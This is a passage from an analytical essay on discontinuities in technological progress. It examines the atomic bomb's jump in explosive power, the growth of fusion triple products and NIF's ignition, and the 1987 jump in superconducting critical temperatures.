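Monthly spending rose 55-fold between January 1943 and its peak in August 1944. The American programme had cost $15 million by August 1942 and about 114 times that by the end of July 1945. In the model of unknown difficulty, with α at 0.3, such an increase gives a 76 percent chance of success. Despite this growth, spending in the peak year was only 0.4 percent of the country's economic output, and the entire programme cost as much as nine days of the war.

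Staff numbers rose just as steeply. The project existed largely on paper in late 1942, and its workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, when builders were already leaving in large numbers. Turnover was high throughout, averaging 20 percent a month among Hanford's construction workers, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Ord puts the total labour at around 220,000 person-years, two thirds of it in construction. Only a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos at any one time.

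### The size of the jump

The usual metric for explosives is the *relative effectiveness factor*, the weight of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of weight of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, the factor for the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2. The first nuclear weapons had a factor of about 4,500.

On an exponential trend, a fourfold increase in 1,000 years means one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 would take 11.1 doublings, or about 5,600 years. On a linear trend of 0.0015 a year, it would take about three million years. The last record before the bomb dates from 1942, so the time between the two makes almost no difference to either figure.

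AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It uses the same exponential method, but its series runs from gunpowder in about the year 800 to the explosive of 1942 and grows slightly more slowly, doubling every 600 years or a little more. Without the early gunpowder, the estimate is still more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's advance, because the bomb's weight includes the casing and machinery, while the older figures are for the explosive alone.

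The estimates range from 3,000 years to three million, so the exact number means very little. But the jump itself is much harder to explain away than that of the *Great Eastern*, which nearly disappears if the earlier trend is fitted with one plausible curve. Even if explosives had been doubling in power every ten years, some fifty times faster than they really were, the bomb would still have been 111 years ahead of the trend, which is a large jump by AI Impacts' standard.

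### The cost of destruction

An air force cares about a bomb's weight because its bombers can carry only so much, but it also cares about cost. AI Impacts compared prices per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, including the programme | $111,000 |
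| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On this metric, the bomb was no improvement in 1945 and may have been worse than conventional explosives. The evidence is weak, because the figure for one more plutonium bomb rests on an anecdote in which an admiral asks the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb cost and is told "about $25 million". The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, so conventional bombs must have cost more than the table suggests. Uranium bombs were much more expensive than plutonium bombs. Ord calculates an operating cost of $97 million each. For an explosion of about 13,000 tons, that is roughly $100,000 a ton in 2014 dollars, excluding the cost of the plants.

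There is no long series of explosives prices, so nobody can calculate a jump in years. The table suggests that cost fell sharply after the war, as the factories went on producing.

Energy is also a poor measure of destruction. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo. The fires destroyed about 16 square miles and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb, which weighed between four and five tons, destroyed a little under 5 square miles. It therefore destroyed about 100 times as much area per ton of bombs as the Tokyo raid, far short of the factor of 2,250 for explosive energy. Much of a nuclear explosion's energy hits the centre with far more force than is needed to destroy it, while a fire spreads by itself.

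The blog post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares nuclear weapons with firebombing by cost per death. It concludes that the wartime bombs were competitive even when the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is included, and that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. The firebombing cost comes from a single thesis, and the post acknowledges uncertainty about how to convert it from pounds, so only the rough order of magnitude is useful. But like the prices of explosives, the comparison shows no great gain in 1945 and rapid progress afterwards.

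A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues for measuring the time needed per target instead of cost, because conventional bombing on this scale took whole campaigns and the atomic bomb took one mission. That is a fair point about what changed for the generals, but the number of missions an air force could fly also matters, and the United States had built only nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests. Another commenter notes that the bombers were slow and increasingly easy for jet fighters to shoot down. Japan in August 1945 was a much easier target than the Soviet Union would have been.

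### Four candidate causes

Grace lists four features of the bomb that might explain the jump: new physics, massive spending, late understanding and a threshold.

The new physics accounts for most of the size of the jump. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while fission releases the far larger energy stored in nuclei. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that the least concentrated nuclear energy is about a thousand times as concentrated as the most concentrated chemical energy, with nothing in between. By her figures, the complete fission of uranium yields about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The first bombs released 4,500 times as much energy as their total weight of TNT would have, which is about 0.03 percent of the figure for complete fission but was still thousands of years ahead of the trend.

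However, new physics does not always produce a jump. Grace's counterexample is the first jet-propelled cars, which only just beat what came before and improved from there. The first nuclear bombs might have done the same, but she argues that the critical mass prevented this, because there is no nuclear explosion below it.

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that much weaker nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so by weight it was still over 400 times as powerful as TNT. If the first nuclear weapon had been no better than that, the jump would have been about 3,900 years. The threshold explains why the record contains no weak nuclear explosives, but the gap in energy is so wide that even weak ones would have produced a jump.

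Spending mainly affected when the bomb arrived. If a lack of money had delayed it by another 50 years, with no better explosive in the meantime, the jump would have been about 5,500 years instead of 5,600. Late understanding of fission also mainly affected the date. Recognising fission in 1934 instead of 1938 would have brought the bomb forward, or at least given everyone longer to think about it, without making it any weaker. Late understanding did make the effort more concentrated, because by the time anyone knew that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a great deal of money to a country at war, so there was no long period of small budgets.

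Governments probably spent so much partly because they expected a jump. Grace compares it to toothpaste that comes only in large buckets: a buyer who would have preferred a small tube may still pay for the bucket. Governments could not buy a slightly better explosive for a slightly larger budget, and the prize was big enough to justify paying for speed. Grace still thinks it was a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

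### The German programme

German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards, before Britain or the United States had one. The project remained small and never reached industrial production, which Wellerstein considers a more important reason for its failure than any gap in German scientists' understanding.

Mistakes still delayed the German program by years. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, probably because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They had to rely on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Most of their experiments used layers of uranium, and they did not try a more efficient arrangement until February 1945. It brought them close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

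Germany had less money and fewer people, and it made no progress on the metric, not even a weaker bomb or a slightly better explosive, as one would expect of an all-or-nothing goal with a high minimum cost. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists, and Ord thinks it probably never considered the kind of uranium bomb that Frisch and Peierls described. Still, a larger budget would have paid for a second set of graphite measurements and for more than one kind of reactor. British physicists made the same mistake about graphite, and the Americans corrected it.

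### What insiders could see coming

A member of the MAUD committee could have forecast the jump in explosive power four years in advance. The committee expected 10 kilograms of uranium-235 to produce an explosion equivalent to 3,600 tons of TNT, and its estimate of the yield per kilogram was right to within a factor of two. It had no reliable way to forecast the date, because that depended on the cost of separating the uranium-235. Manhattan Project managers could later track the plants' output and estimate when there would be enough material. Those estimates changed whenever Los Alamos revised its estimate of the critical mass, and Chadwick describes the scientists' mood swinging between elation and depression as the amount they needed fell and rose.

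Outsiders had some clues about the bomb, but could not tell from them how near it was. Physicists published the principle of the chain reaction in 1939, and that April the *New York Times* reported that enormous explosions might be possible. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading American physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. The record of conventional explosives did not help, since none of the progress towards the bomb showed up there.

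Soviet spies obtained a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists saw it. But Ord considers the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets, because governments hesitated to risk so much money on a problem that might take decades to solve. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

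## Controlled fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and, like fission, releases energy. Hydrogen bombs have used it since the 1950s, and physicists have tried for about as long to control it well enough to generate electricity. The easiest reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest.

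Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if the fuel is extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas in which the electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million °C. The neutrons that fusion produces escape, but the helium nuclei can stay in the plasma and heat it. The plasma also loses energy, partly as X-rays, and below about 4.3 keV the X-rays alone carry away more energy than the helium supplies. A plasma *ignites* when this self-heating exceeds all the losses.

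### Gain and the triple product

*Gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied to the fuel. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson showed that it depends on the temperature and on the density multiplied by the confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma holds its heat. Physicists often combine all three:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

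The density is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, so the numbers are very large, and this section gives them in units of 10^18 keV seconds per cubic metre.

According to *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021), a practical power plant probably needs a gain of at least 20 if magnets confine the plasma, or 100 if lasers compress it. For an ideal plasma at 15 keV, the paper's equations give a triple product of about 500 for a gain of 1 and 2,300 for a gain of 20. Real plasmas are cooler at the edge and contain impurities, which roughly doubles the requirement, to around 5,000 for a magnetic power plant.

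### From ZETA to the big tokamaks

Most of the records belong to the *tokamak*, a Soviet design. It holds the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber, using magnetic coils and a current that flows through the plasma itself. In 1968 a Moscow group under Lev Artsimovich reported that its T-3 tokamak was far ahead of Western machines. Western physicists were sceptical until a British team took a laser to Moscow the following year and used it to measure the plasma's temperature.

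The table shows selected records from the latest version of Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The last column gives the average doubling time since the row above.

| Year | Machine | Triple product | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 0.0009 | |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 | 2.7 years |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 | 0.8 years |
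| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 24 | 1.0 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 120 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Britain (European project) | 610 | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 790 | 9 years |

The triple product rose almost 900,000-fold in 38 years. It doubled every 1.9 years on average, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

T-3's result was 200 times that year's result from the Model C, an American machine of a different type. It may have been a jump, but the compilation has only ZETA before it, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The rate of progress clearly changed afterward. Princeton quickly rebuilt the Model C as a tokamak, other laboratories built their own, and the record rose 1,200-fold in nine years. None of the later records was more than about five years ahead of the trend before it.

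Even abrupt discoveries did not produce a jump in fusion performance. In 1982 physicists found that a tokamak plasma suddenly starts to hold its heat much better if it is heated strongly enough. They used this high-confinement mode for decades without being able to predict reliably how much heating it takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a model that researchers in Lausanne say can predict this. Better confinement helped the big machines of the 1990s, but it was only one of the three factors in the triple product, and those machines took years to build.

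TFTR's triple product record of February 1995 still stood among magnetic machines when Wurzel and Hsu updated their compilation in August 2025. TFTR was further from a useful reactor than the record suggests, because much of the triple product came from an ion temperature of 43 keV, well above the temperature at which extra heat helps most. The shot's gain was only 0.16. JET had a lower triple product in 1997 but produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.6, which is still the record for magnetic machines.

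### Whether money explains the pause

American spending on magnetic fusion rose from roughly $40 million in 1973 to over $300 million in 1977 and peaked at about $470 million in 1984. By 1997 it had fallen to around $230 million, a cut of about two thirds after inflation. A 1976 government plan set out five budgets. The largest was supposed to produce a demonstration power plant by about 1990, and the smallest might never produce one. Actual spending soon fell below the smallest, and many fusion scientists give this as the reason there is still no power plant.

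The timing partly supports them. Large tokamaks take about a decade to plan and build, so TFTR and JET were funded from the budgets of the 1970s and early 1980s. The pause began about ten years after the cuts did. At the pace of 1984 to 1991, raising the triple product from TFTR's record to 5,000, which is less than three doublings, would have taken about eight years.

But progress had already slowed before the cuts could have had much effect. The triple product doubled every year or so until 1978, then every two and a half to three years, although budgets had risen several-fold. Alcator A was a fairly small university machine, while TFTR and JET each cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In computer chips, too, each further doubling took more research.

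Money also hasn't been enough to end the pause. In 2006 seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed to build ITER, a much larger tokamak in France. Its cost has passed $20 billion, and it isn't due to use deuterium and tritium at full power until 2039. Building a single, very expensive machine with seven partners is slow, and problems with its parts have caused further delays.

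The pause is also partly due to the experiments' goals. JET's 2021 and 2023 campaigns were rehearsals for ITER and aimed for long, stable pulses rather than a record triple product. They set records for the fusion energy from one pulse, first 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ), at gains of 0.33 and 0.37.

Lack of money probably explains why nobody built a successor to TFTR and JET in the 1990s, but not why that successor had to be so expensive. It is also unclear whether a bigger budget would have led to a power plant by now, because a plant has to be reliable and affordable as well, and the triple product doesn't measure those things.

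### The National Ignition Facility

Lasers can instead compress a tiny amount of fuel so strongly that much of the reaction takes place before the fuel flies apart. This avoids the need to hold a thin plasma for seconds. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California has worked on this since the 1960s with a series of ever larger lasers. It started building the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in 1997, mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them. The facility cost about $3.5 billion.

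NIF aims 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about a centimetre long. The beams heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. A capsule 2 millimetres wide, now usually made of diamond, sits in the middle of the cylinder with a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium inside. The X-rays blast away the capsule's surface, and the recoil drives the rest inwards at about 400 kilometres a second. A *hot spot* containing about a tenth of the fuel forms at the centre. If it ignites, the reaction spreads to the colder fuel around it.

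Livermore planned to achieve ignition by the end of 2012. The campaign ended that September with a best yield of about 2.5 kilojoules (kJ), roughly a thousandth of the laser energy. The implosions were less even than computer models had predicted, and bits of the capsule mixed with the fuel and cooled it. The physicists had the laser they had asked for, but they had underestimated the difficulty.

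Over the next nine years they worked through these problems one at a time. A slide presentation by LLNL lists the best yield of each campaign and the main changes behind it. A stronger opening to the laser pulse made the implosion more stable and raised the yield to 25 kJ. Diamond capsules, better symmetry and a thinner tube for filling the capsule raised it to 55 kJ. Larger capsules, which absorb more energy, then produced 100 kJ in November 2020 and 170 kJ the following February. Ross, Ralph and colleagues (2021) reported in *Experiments conducted in the burning plasma regime with inertial fusion implosions* that in some of these shots the fusion reactions heated the fuel more than the compression did.

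On 8 August 2021 a shot at NIF yielded 1.37 MJ, eight times the previous record and more than twice what its designers expected. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) shows that the shot met nine versions of Lawson's condition for ignition. It did not meet the US National Academies' definition of ignition, which requires more fusion energy than laser energy. Attempts to repeat the shot reached at most about half its yield. On 5 December 2022 a shot with a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy (2.05 MJ) yielded 3.15 MJ, which met the Academies' definition too.

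### Why a little more compression matters so much

At NIF's temperatures, the fuel's self-heating increases with roughly the 3.6th power of the temperature, according to the formulas in Abu-Shawareb and colleagues' paper. Fuel that is 10 percent hotter heats itself about 40 percent faster, which makes it hotter still. Without losses, the temperature would run away, typically within some tens of trillionths of a second. The outcome depends on whether the fuel stays together that long.

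Suppose the fuel in one implosion flies apart after 80 percent of the time it needs to run away. Squeezing it into a smaller ball makes it denser and hotter, so it runs away sooner, although it also flies apart sooner. This simple model, which ignores losses, gives the following yields.

| Radius of the compressed fuel | Share of the necessary time | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 85% | 1.3 |
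| 98% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 97% | 97% | 3.3 |
| 96% | 103% | runaway |

The last 4 percent of compression makes the difference between modest self-heating and ignition. Real fuel also loses heat as it expands, so the yield never becomes infinite, but the effect is similar. Small faults, such as a slightly lopsided implosion or a speck of carbon in the hot spot, can therefore keep the fuel just below the threshold.

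After ignition, the yield depends mostly on how much of the surrounding fuel burns. The August 2021 shot burned about 2 percent of its fuel (Callahan, *Achieving a burning plasma on the National Ignition Facility Laser*, 2021). By 2025 the share was close to 12 percent (LLNL, *The Future of Ignition*, 2025).

### Whether ignition was a jump

NIF's best yield rose from 2.5 kJ in September 2012 to 170 kJ in February 2021, or about 65 percent a year. At that rate, the eightfold increase of August 2021 would have taken a little over four years. It took six months, which put it 3.7 years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years needed to count as a jump.

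A straight line through the same two yields would make ignition a jump of about 60 years. Neither this line nor the exponential fits the records well, because the yield rose quickly until 2014, slowly until 2019 and then quickly again. The exponential seems the better choice for a yield that had already grown 68-fold, but it is not obviously right. Ignition was certainly a large step, but whether it counts as a jump depends on which trend is used.

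The record then returned to its earlier growth rate of about 65 percent a year, rising from 1.37 MJ in August 2021 to 8.6 MJ in April 2025.

Conditions in the fuel changed less than the yield did. The next table compares the August shot with the best shot of February 2021, using Abu-Shawareb and colleagues' measurements. The work done on the fuel is calculated from their figures for yield and fuel gain.

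| | February 2021 | August 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser energy | 1.93 MJ | 1.92 MJ | 1.0 |
| Work done on the fuel | 23 kJ | 18 kJ | 0.8 |
| Hot-spot pressure (billion atmospheres) | 350 | 570 | 1.6 |
| Hot-spot temperature | 5.7 keV | 10.9 keV | 1.9 |
| Fusion yield | 0.17 MJ | 1.37 MJ | 8 |

Neither the laser nor the implosion put more energy into the fuel in August. The designers had narrowed the holes where the beams enter, so that fewer X-rays escaped, and used the retained energy to push on the capsule for longer. They had also narrowed the filling tube from 5 to 2 thousandths of a millimetre and removed most defects in the diamond. Self-heating caused much of the rise in temperature and pressure.

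The triple product did not jump. Wurzel and Hsu give 16,000 for the August shot, compared with 13,000 in February and 17,000 for a shot in 2017. These figures are not comparable with those for tokamaks, because laser fusion has a different threshold and time is measured differently. They warn that the metric stops being useful at ignition, since burning fuel flies apart faster and its confinement time falls. Even so, the series does not show conditions stagnating before 2021 and then suddenly rising. NIF crossed a threshold in small steps, and the result changed far more than the conditions did, as with the fission bomb's critical mass.

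Physicists had known for decades that the ignition threshold existed, but they misjudged how much work it would take to reach it. The first sign in the yields that ignition was close, a 100 kJ shot, came only about nine months before it.

### Laser energy and wall-plug energy

The gain of 1.5 in December 2022 is the ratio of fusion energy to the laser energy that entered the target. NIF draws far more energy from the grid than its lasers deliver to the target. Hurricane (2023), a Livermore physicist, gives the energy at each stage. The capacitors that power the lasers store 300 to 400 MJ, of which 1 to 1.9 MJ reaches the target as laser light. The capsule absorbs 0.15 to 0.25 MJ of X-rays, and only 0.01 to 0.02 MJ reaches the fuel.

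A shot's gain therefore depends on which energy input its output is compared with. In April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) gives this shot a gain of about 4.1 relative to the laser light and about 400 relative to the energy in the fuel. Relative to the 300 MJ of electricity used to power the lasers, the gain was about 0.03.

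A power plant would have to do much better than break even. *Uniformity of fuel target implosion in Heavy Ion Fusion* (2015) assumes that the plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity and can spare at most a quarter of that electricity for the machine that compresses the fuel. Then

gain on the target × efficiency of the compressing machine > 10

A machine that is 10 to 33 percent efficient needs a gain of roughly 30 to 100. NIF's lasers, built with 1990s technology, are about 0.7 percent efficient and would need a gain of more than 1,400. Even with lasers that are 10 percent efficient, the required gain would be 24 times the record.

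The plant would also have to fire about 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. At 10 shots a second, it would use 864,000 very precisely made targets a day. NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

### Results and schedules to late 2026

NIF's record yield of 8.6 MJ came from a better diamond capsule. The diamond contains a little tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating up too early. In older capsules the tungsten layer had abrupt edges, which caused more of the capsule to mix with the fuel. In the new capsules the tungsten concentration changes gradually. According to the Russian report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), this raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the nearest comparable shot, without more laser energy. As of November 2026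 the record had stood for 19 months.

Implosions have also become less fragile. In summer 2025, a team led by Los Alamos cut windows into the metal cylinder to let X-rays out for other experiments, and the shot still yielded 2.4 MJ, according to Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026). However, LLNL does not expect yields of around 100 MJ from the present laser, because more power could damage its optics.

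The main recent record in magnetic confinement is for duration. In January 2025 the Chinese tokamak EAST held a plasma at 100 million °C in high-confinement mode for 1,066 seconds, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Top 10 News for S&T Advances of China for the Year 2025* (2026). Duration matters because a power plant would need to run steadily, but EAST's best triple product in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation is about 10, one eightieth of TFTR's.

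Private companies' published results are further behind those of public machines than the companies' publicity may suggest. The highest triple product from a private magnetic machine in the same compilation is 6.3, from Tokamak Energy's ST40 in 2022, which public tokamaks had passed by 1978. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced that it had heated a plasma past 1 keV, as reported in MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). The electrons in T-3 were about that hot in 1969. However, General Fusion is testing a different and possibly cheaper method, which crushes the plasma with a liquid or solid metal wall.

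Another company, Fuse, claims the highest neutron output of any fusion company, at 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot (Proctor (2026), *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Producing that many neutrons releases at most about 4 joules of fusion energy, less than a millionth of NIF's record.

Investors are paying for much larger machines. Inertia (2026), which wants to build a power plant based on NIF's method, announced a partnership with Livermore after raising $450 million. That is nearly as much in cash terms as the American magnetic programme received in its best year. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency. The company aims to get more fusion energy from a shot than the whole facility stores for it.

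For magnetic fusion, Wurzel and Hsu list projected triple products of about 6,200 in 2027 for SPARC, a compact American tokamak with very strong magnets, and 7,400 in 2039 for ITER. Either would be eight or nine times TFTR's record. These are design targets, and the dates are those announced by 2025, after both projects had been delayed.

No magnetic machine has yet produced as much fusion power as the heating power it received, and no fusion machine of any kind has produced more energy than it drew from the grid. Nobody has generated a useful amount of electricity from fusion, and nobody has shown that a reactor can make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, or that its walls can withstand years of neutron bombardment.

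## High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The record for the highest temperature at which this happens jumped in 1987, a year after two researchers at IBM found an unexpected new kind of superconducting material. Most of the money and people arrived after the jump, whereas fusion had large budgets decades before its best results.

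Below its *critical temperature*, a superconductor has zero electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). Physicists prefer to see both effects before they accept a claim of superconductivity, because a faulty electrical contact can look like zero resistance. They give critical temperatures in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero, −273 °C, so room temperature is about 295 K.

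The table gives the main records at normal pressure. Most are from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K |
| 1913 | Lead | 7.2 K |
| 1930 | Niobium | 9.2 K |
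| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18 K |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 K |
| 1988 | Bismuth-based copper oxide | 105 K |
| 1988 | Thallium-based copper oxide | 125 K |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide (Hg1223) | 133 K |
| 2026 | Hg1223 after pressure treatment | 151 K |

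YBCO was the first superconductor to work above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Liquid nitrogen is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

### The supposed ceiling at 30 K

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity with what became known as BCS theory. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly closer together. They spring back slowly, so for a moment there is extra positive charge behind the electron, which attracts a second one. The two form a pair, and pairs can flow without resistance until heat breaks them up. In the simplest version of the theory,

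critical temperature = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ (theta) is the frequency of the crystal's vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ (lambda) is the strength of the attraction. With a Θ of 300 K, the formula gives 12 K for a λ of 0.3 and 28 K for a λ of 0.4.

Many physicists concluded that superconductivity was limited to about 30 K, and the slow progress since 1954 seemed to support this. The limit came from an additional argument rather than from the formula itself. According to this argument, a crystal with a much stronger attraction would distort into some other form before it could superconduct. This turned out to be wrong even for materials that follow BCS theory. One of them, magnesium diboride, was found to superconduct at 39 K in 2001, and others have since done so above 200 K under pressure.

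### From Zurich to Houston

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began looking for superconductors among metal oxides at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983. Most oxides are insulators, and specialists in superconductivity were working on metals and alloys. Müller suspected that in certain oxides the electrons would interact unusually strongly with the crystal. They had no large programme behind them, and Bednorz at first did the work alongside his other duties. They spent more than two years on nickel oxides and other oxides without success.

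In late 1985 Bednorz read a paper by French chemists in Caen about an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper that conducted well. The chemists had measured it only down to about −100 °C. Bednorz made similar samples, cooled them much further, and in January 1986 saw their resistance drop sharply. After adjusting the recipe, he and Müller reported signs of superconductivity beginning at about 35 K. They published in a German journal, with a title that called the superconductivity "possible", and few people paid attention until a group in Tokyo confirmed the result late that year.

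Ching-Wu Chu's group in Houston then found that squeezing the compound raised its critical temperature to around 50 K. This suggested replacing some of its atoms with smaller ones, which would shrink the crystal without outside pressure. In January 1987 Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu and his group in Alabama replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, and with Chu they measured superconductivity at 93 K. The new material, YBCO, has a different crystal structure from the first compound, so the substitution worked partly by luck. A group in Beijing found the same material independently within weeks.

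Laboratories all over the world joined in. The ingredients were ordinary powders, and anyone with a furnace and some liquid nitrogen could repeat the experiment. In March 1987, about 2,000 physicists attended a session in New York that lasted until three in the morning. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October. By 1988, researchers had found new copper oxides, or *cuprates*, that superconducted at temperatures up to 125 K.

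### The size of the jump

The record rose from 4.2 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, which is 0.41 K a year. YBCO added 58 K a year later:

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 = about 140 years

AI Impacts gets the same figure, and Grace includes YBCO among her ten large robust jumps. AI Impacts calculates 26 years for the first cuprate. Grace regards that compound as surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. It broke the supposed ceiling and was a ceramic, but 35 K was not radically above the trend. YBCO produced the jump on the metric, though its composition was much less surprising because it was a variation on a known compound. Anyone who understood what the 35 K result meant had a few months' warning that the old trend might no longer hold.

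If YBCO had been the first cuprate discovered, the jump would have been about 220 years. Grace wonders why the least surprising cuprate came first. She guesses that many such compounds exist and become famous only if somebody finds them before the more exciting ones.

Here too, whether the jump counts as large depends on the choice of trend. On an exponential trend, the first cuprate came only 3 years early and YBCO 34 years early, which is still a jump but not a large one. But a straight line fits the earlier records better. A straight line drawn from 1911 to 1974 gives 13 K for 1941 and an exponential gives 9.5 K, while the actual record was 16 K. The straight line's estimate of 140 years is therefore the better one.

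### What the larger effort achieved

Research on cuprates raised the record by another 40 K between 1987 and 1993. AI Impacts finds that progress sped up with YBCO, from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year, but at normal pressure the faster pace did not last. Hg1223 held the record from 1993 until 2026, although some groups reported 138 K for a version containing thallium in the 1990s. Even counting the latest record, the gain since 1993 averages about 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. Far more people were working on the problem than before 1986, so progress per researcher must have fallen a great deal.

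On the earlier linear trend, the record would not have reached 133 K until about 2225, so the field had moved far ahead of that trend. It may also have found the best cuprates early. Chemists have since discovered other families of superconductors, including iron-based ones in 2008, but none superconducts at a higher temperature than the best cuprates at normal pressure. Physicists still have no agreed theory of why cuprates superconduct, which makes it hard to predict which materials would be better.

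A group led by Liangzi Deng and Chu, one of the people behind the 1987 jump, set the record of 151 K. Pressure raises the critical temperature of Hg1223 to as much as 164 K, and the group found a way to keep some of that gain after the pressure is released. They squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre wide between two diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly. The best sample had been under 18.9 gigapascals (GPa), or nearly 190,000 atmospheres. When they released the pressure at 77 K instead, the critical temperature was only 139 K.

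The 151 K figure is the temperature at which resistance starts to drop steeply, not the temperature at which it reaches zero. The improvement is also fragile. One sample fell from 147 to 143 K after warming to room temperature, and it had a critical temperature of about 140 K once it was out of the press. Magnetic measurements suggested that about 78 percent of this sample was superconducting, so the effect was not confined to a few thin threads. (Another sample showed a drop in resistance at 172 K, which the group has never managed to reproduce.)

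### Hydrides

The highest critical temperatures belong to *hydrides*, compounds rich in hydrogen. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fast, which should raise the critical temperature according to BCS theory. In the simple formula, a Θ of 2,000 K with a λ of 0.4 gives about 185 K instead of 28 K, though the attraction in real hydrides is too strong for this formula to apply. But these compounds exist only under enormous pressure.

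According to the American Physical Society (APS), a German team reported in 2015 that hydrogen sulfide superconducts at 203 K and 155 GPa, and reports of lanthanum hydride superconducting at 250 K and 170 GPa followed in 2019. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* that two groups confirmed the lanthanum compound. At AI Impacts' rate of 5.7 K a year, the rise from 203 to 250 K would have taken about eight years, so it came only about four years early.

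Hydride researchers, unlike Bednorz and Müller, could use computers to predict which compounds should form and to estimate their critical temperatures, so experimenters knew what to try. Theorists proposed lanthanum hydride in 2017, two years before the confirmed results. These predictions make each record less surprising, though the experiments are still difficult.

In October 2025 a group at Jilin University in China claimed the first room-temperature superconductor, a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that starts to superconduct at 298 K under 260 GPa (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*). Their colleagues had predicted 296 K at 250 GPa. The group raised the pressure because about ten attempts at 200 to 250 GPa had given nothing better than lanthanum hydride.

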